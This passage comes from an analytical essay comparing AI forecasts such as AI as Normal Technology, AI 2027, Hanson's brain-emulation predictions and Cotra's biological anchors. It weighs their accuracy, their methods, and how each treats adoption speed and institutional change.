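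Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published the main rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In slides of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between developing new methods, turning them into products, individuals starting to use those products, and organizations adapting to them. The last two stages are slower, and better models directly speed up only the first. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the argument, points out that "decades" would have sounded fast to most people before ChatGPT. Hanson expected ems to take longer than that.

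Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call their central claim "almost tautological" to people who share their view of how technology spreads. Their more specific predictions are easier to check. They predict that the world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025, and that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

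The evidence on AI persuasion is mixed so far. Collier told Kokotajlo that AI can be highly persuasive in some settings, but that she reads the research as showing that people seldom change their core political beliefs. Neither point shows whether AI could persuade people to act against their own interests better than a trained person could.

The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, and that the internet had taken about five years to spread as far. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access and occasional use are only the beginning. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. Both figures can be right, but the second is a better measure of how much work has changed.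 The claim that the change will take decades is "not yet testable".

### Comparing forecasts of different kinds

These forecasts differ so much in length and ambition that a single ranking would mislead.

| Forecast | How far it looks ahead | Technology expected | Clearest success | Clearest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation, 1994–2018 | About a century | Scanned brains | Price of copyable work falls toward running cost | Slow progress in other AI |
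| Job-by-job estimates, 2013 | No firm date | Machine learning and robots | Unstructured manual work stays hard | Software engineers at low risk |
| AI services, 2019 | Open-ended | Many cooperating systems | AI does research tasks | Language models |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | About 30 years | Larger neural networks | Computing drives progress | Pace of better algorithms |
| *What 2026 Looks Like*, 2021 | 5 years | Language models | Agents that call on other agents | Propaganda and separate internets |
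| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A few years | AI agents | Programming agents spread first | Pace of progress in 2025 |

Hanson said little about the near future, so there is little to compare with Kokotajlo's story. The closest is his expectation in the mid-2010s that excitement about AI would fade as it had before, which was wrong.

The forecasters also differ in how clearly they said what would prove them wrong. Cotra identified her weakest number and gave readers tools to change it, so others could find the error and rerun the calculation. Her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favor, because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that they would then probably be wrong about nearly everything. Hanson told Wright what would prove his view of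 competition wrong, but gave no comparable test for his claim that emulation would come first.

### Whether the later writers had an easier task

The forecasters who expected the right technology were mostly those who wrote last. Hanson's book came out before anyone had built a large language model, and Drexler wrote just before GPT-2. Cotra and Kokotajlo had seen GPT-3. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was "just reasoning through the implications of the technology that was already available", and he credits luck for getting some of the years exactly right. If this explanation is right, the emulation writers expected the wrong technology mainly because they wrote too early.

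That explains a lot, but other people saw language models and still misjudged them. The researchers who answered the 2022 survey knew about GPT-3 and gave a median of 2060. Frey and Osborne had used GPT-4 when they suggested that its successors might not be much better. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Hanson widened his window for faster growth to centuries. Kokotajlo did better partly because he assumed that models would keep growing as they had in recent years, an idea he took from Cotra's work.

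Even before seeing a language model, McCluskey and one of Hanson's blog readers doubted that emulation would win. Neither gave a date or described the systems that followed, but they had the same evidence as Hanson and were closer to being right about which technology would win.

Hindsight also affects which forecasts people remember. Collier interviewed Kokotajlo because his essay had done well, and would not have interviewed someone whose 2021 story got everything wrong. This matters less than it would for stock tips, because few people write year-by-year forecasts, so there were few others who might have got lucky instead.

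### What the other methods left out

Most of these methods were designed to estimate what machines could do or when they could do it. Cotra's calculation ends when someone can afford to train human-level AI, and the surveys ask little about what such a system would cost to run. Frey and Osborne estimated, one occupation at a time, whether a machine could do the work. Their method would give the same score to a machine that costs nearly as much as a person and to one that its owner can copy for the price of the hardware, though the two would affect wages very differently.

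The emulation literature started from the idea of copyable workers. By 1994 Hanson had worked out why a few workers willing to be copied could set the wage for everyone in their trade, and in 2010 Shulman described starting many short-lived copies from one well-prepared state. Kokotajlo's AI bureaucracies, from 2021, come closest to Shulman's idea, but he reached them by asking what people could do with a text predictor. Hanson's and Shulman's reasoning didn't depend on a particular technology, so it still held after the guess that emulations would come first proved wrong.

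It did leave out the time needed to reorganize work and institutions around new technology, which is central for both Frey and Osborne and Narayanan and Kapoor. Frey and Osborne note that nobody automated lamplighters by building robots that carry ladders and climb lampposts. Engineers usually rearrange the work until a machine can do it, which takes time even when the machine is cheap. Institutions can be even slower to change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the enormous costs of not modernizing it have become apparent. Hanson could largely skip this step because an em could take over a job just as a person had left it, which most AI agents can't do.
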